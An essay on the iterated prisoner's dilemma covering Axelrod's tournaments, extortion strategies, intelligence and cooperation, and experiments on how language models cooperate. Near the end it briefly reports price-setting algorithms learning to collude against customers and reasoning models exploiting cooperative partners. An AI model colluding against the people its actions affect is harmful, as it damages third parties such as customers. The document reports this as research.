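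The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Each can stay silent, which helps the other, or inform on him. In the usual experimental version, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

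Suppose Ann and Ben play a prisoner's dilemma once. If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, and so does he. Two players who want only points and reason perfectly will therefore defect and get 1 each, while two who missed this reasoning might cooperate and get 3 each.

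### Axelrod's tournaments

The situation changes when the same players meet repeatedly. Around 1980, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the game against one another. According to *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, each program played 200 rounds against every other program, itself and one that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the winner, *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It was the shortest program in the tournament. Tit for tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, which had 62 entries from people who knew the results of the first.

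Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent, because it never defects first. It won because it and its opponents usually both scored well, while more aggressive programs got stuck in rounds of mutual defection. A much more sophisticated entry called Downing estimated how its opponent responded to each move and then chose the move it expected to score best. But it initially assumed that its moves didn't affect its opponents' moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Many opponents retaliated, and Downing finished tenth out of fifteen.

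### When cooperation can last

Tit for tat does not do well in all circumstances. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *w* that the players will meet for another. Someone whose opponent plays tit for tat can expect these totals:

- cooperating every time: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)
- defecting every time: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)
- alternating, starting with a defection: 5 + 0 + 5w² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − w²)

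Against tit for tat, constant defection earns 5 once and 1 from then on. It does no better than cooperation if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, so w must be at least 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 in one round and 0 in the next, when tit for tat retaliates. It does no better than cooperation if 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3. Axelrod proved that if neither strategy beats cooperation, no other strategy does.

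| Against tit for tat | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5.0 | 7.5 | **12.0** |
| Always defect | 5.7 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Alternate | **6.0** | **7.8** | 11.4 |

Tit for tat is the same very simple program in all three columns, but whether it can keep cooperation going depends on how likely the players are to meet again (w). At w = 0.75, its opponents have good reason to cooperate with it. At w = 0.6, they do better by exploiting it every other round, and if players copy whoever is doing well, cooperation will start to break down.

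A high w doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a group where everyone always defects, a single tit for tat player loses points in the first round and never recovers them. Researchers also disagree about how stable cooperation is once it has begun. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton concluded that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable, but Bendor and Swistak (1995, *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*) note that others have made different claims. One difficulty is that unconditional cooperators do just as well as tit for tat when nobody defects, so their numbers can grow by chance, leaving many players for a defector to exploit.

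### Extorting someone who merely adapts

Repetition can also make exploitation possible. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who understands the game can force an unequal split on one who doesn't. For example, she can ensure that, over a long game, her average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as her opponent's does. One way to do this is to cooperate with the following probabilities:

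- 11/13 if both players cooperated in the last round;
- 1/2 if she cooperated and he defected;
- 7/26 if she defected and he cooperated;
- 0 if both defected.

If he always cooperates, she will cooperate in about 7 rounds out of 11. Her average is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and his is (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. If he always defects, both end up averaging 1. Someone who simply adjusts his play to raise his own score will therefore learn to cooperate all the time, which is what she wants.

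Press and Dyson conclude that a player can do better only if he has a "theory of mind" about his opponent, meaning that he can think about what she is trying to do. He could then refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. He would lose 0.91 points a round by refusing, but she would lose 2.73. Intelligence helps her exploit him and helps him resist, but it doesn't make either of them fair.

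The success of extortion also depends on who plays whom. Two players who both use the probabilities above end up with 1 point each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that strategies of this kind evolve into less coercive ones, and *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that evolving populations tend to favour generous strategies. But *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations. For instance, a landlord who extorts tenants may never have to rent from another landlord who does the same.

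In experiments with people, extortion did not always work. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a computer played either an extortionate or a generous strategy. Extortion earned more than generosity when people played 500 rounds and knew that their opponent was a computer, but not when they played only 60 rounds or didn't know what they were playing against. People may be willing to lose points to punish someone who treats them unfairly, but see no reason to punish a machine. If so, they were taking what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards the computer.

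Game theorists already knew that repetition doesn't guarantee fairness. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* explains that, under the "folk theorem", a game like this has many equilibria if it goes on long enough. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Most of these equilibria give one player more than the other.

### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

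Tit for tat shows that cooperation needs very little intelligence. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested whether more intelligent people nevertheless make better use of the chance to cooperate.

University of Warwick students took a test of abstract reasoning and came back two days later to play for money. Higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions, and hardly any of them guessed why. Each student played a series of repeated games, with a new anonymous partner for each game. Players got 48 each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing.

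Both groups started out cooperating at about the same rate. By the end, the higher-scoring group was cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the lower-scoring group about 40%. The higher-scoring group also earned more.

The difference in cooperation doesn't seem to come from higher scorers being nicer people. When Proto and colleagues asked participants whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel good, the two groups gave similar answers. Higher scorers were also at least as quick to retaliate when a partner defected. But lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points and could lose them far more in later rounds. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it.

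The gap disappeared when the researchers changed the game. When the chance of another round was only 50%, both groups cooperated at similarly low rates, apart from one session of higher scorers. In a game called the stag hunt, both groups soon learned to cooperate and did equally well. A player who abandons mutual cooperation in that game gets 25 instead of 48, so nobody gains by defecting, even in the short run. Intelligence therefore made a difference when cooperation was worthwhile but required people to resist a short-term gain.

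Players' uncertainty about their partners can explain the low cooperation at 50%, even though with these payoffs, cooperating with someone who plays tit for tat is worthwhile whenever w is at least 0.08. Suppose a player's partner either plays tit for tat or always defects, and she is choosing between the same two strategies. At w = 0.5, she can expect to gain 21 points by playing tit for tat if he does too, and to lose 13 if he always defects. Playing tit for tat is therefore worth the risk only if she thinks there is at least a 13/34, or 38%, chance that he is playing it too. She needs less trust to start cooperating when the relationship is likely to last longer. At w = 0.75, the possible gain rises to 67 and the loss is still 13, so a 16% chance is enough.

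A student's payoff depended on their partners as well as their own ability. Proto and colleagues estimate that being in a lower-scoring session rather than a mixed one lowered a student's payoff by about 3 points a round, after adjusting for the student's own score. In the mixed sessions, cooperation rose among both higher and lower scorers.

However, mixing people of different intelligence may work less well if they know how intelligent their partners are. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues later found, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players put less trust in less intelligent partners. In one version of another game, in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

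### Reasoning in language models

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary language models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each model played 100 single-round games of the prisoner's dilemma and 100 of a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players decide whether to pay into a common fund, which is doubled and split equally among them, so a player who pays in a dollar gets back only 50 cents of it. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

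| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, though the difference was small for Claude. Defecting in a single round made sense if the aim was to collect points. But Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but the group as a whole earned less.

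This looks like the opposite of what Proto and colleagues found, but their students knew they would probably meet the same partner again. Li and Shirado deliberately did not tell the models that the game would be repeated, only that "future interactions are uncertain". The o1 model may have reasoned well about a different game from the one it was playing.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and reasoning no longer separates cooperators from defectors as clearly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four similar games. In single rounds, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

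Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules. On a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7 in single rounds. They averaged 59 when they played repeatedly with the same partners, and 80 when they could agree on binding payments that depended on each other's moves. When partners changed every round and models could only look up a partner's record, the average was between 23 and 32. The models had the same abilities and selfish instructions throughout, so the differences came from the rules.

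Other experiments left models freer to follow their own tendencies. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences between developers explained more of the variation than model size or reasoning ability. This fits the idea that cooperation depends largely on training, though the most advanced models played each game only once against each of several fixed strategies.

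Results also vary with the details of the experiment. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) asked four models to write complete strategies instead of choosing single moves, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) found that several small models cooperated more than 80% of the time even when their partners kept changing, compared with 28.5% for people. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 100% of rounds when it answered without reasoning, however much of the game's history it saw. But Affonso found that the same model cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent cooperated, and 22% after its opponent defected. Drawing conclusions about a model's character from any one of these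 experiments is therefore risky.

### Cooperating against other people

Cooperation can be wrong. The two suspects in the original prisoner's dilemma cooperate by staying silent, and they may well have committed the crime. In the 1990s, the American company Archer Daniels Midland secretly agreed with Asian competitors on the price of lysine, an additive in animal feed. On a recording made for the FBI, one of the company's executives said that its competitors were its friends and its customers were the enemy. Each company could have won customers by undercutting the others, so they were cooperating in the game theorist's sense by keeping the price high.

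Collusion can arise without executives or even an agreement. Affonso cites research by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who found that simple price-setting algorithms learned to collude without being programmed to. In a 2004 rerun of Axelrod's tournament, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Most of them then gave up points to raise the scores of a few others, which took the top three places.

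These cases limit what we can conclude from the experiments about the claim that morality lies in interaction. The results fit the version on which some moral qualities belong to interactions, because the same student or model did better or worse under different arrangements. But the experiments measured cooperation, which need not be moral. A cartel's cooperation also belongs to an interaction, and tit for tat cooperates reliably without being a moral agent. The experiments offer little evidence that people become moral agents through interaction, since the Warwick students were already moral agents when they arrived. They also cannot show that nobody is a moral agent outside interaction, because every player had a partner.

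Cooperation for strategic reasons also stops when the other side can no longer retaliate. Affonso told the models that each game would last ten rounds, so a defection in the tenth would go unpunished. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds, whereas people typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that the model may not have reasoned that it could defect in the last round without punishment.

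Some people can never retaliate. If a victim always cooperates, exploiting her earns 5/(1 − w) and cooperating with her earns 3/(1 − w), so exploitation earns more however long the relationship lasts. Hume took a similar view of justice. He imagined creatures who were rational but too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, and said we should treat them gently out of humanity but would owe them no justice. Most people would now say such creatures could be wronged as seriously as anyone else.

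Audrey, whose carer looks out of the window while feeding her, is in a similar position. She can't retaliate at the next meal, so it makes no difference how many meals there will be. A manager could watch the meals and dismiss carers who neglect residents, which would give the carer a selfish reason to do better. But the manager would need a reason to watch other than fear of what Audrey might do.
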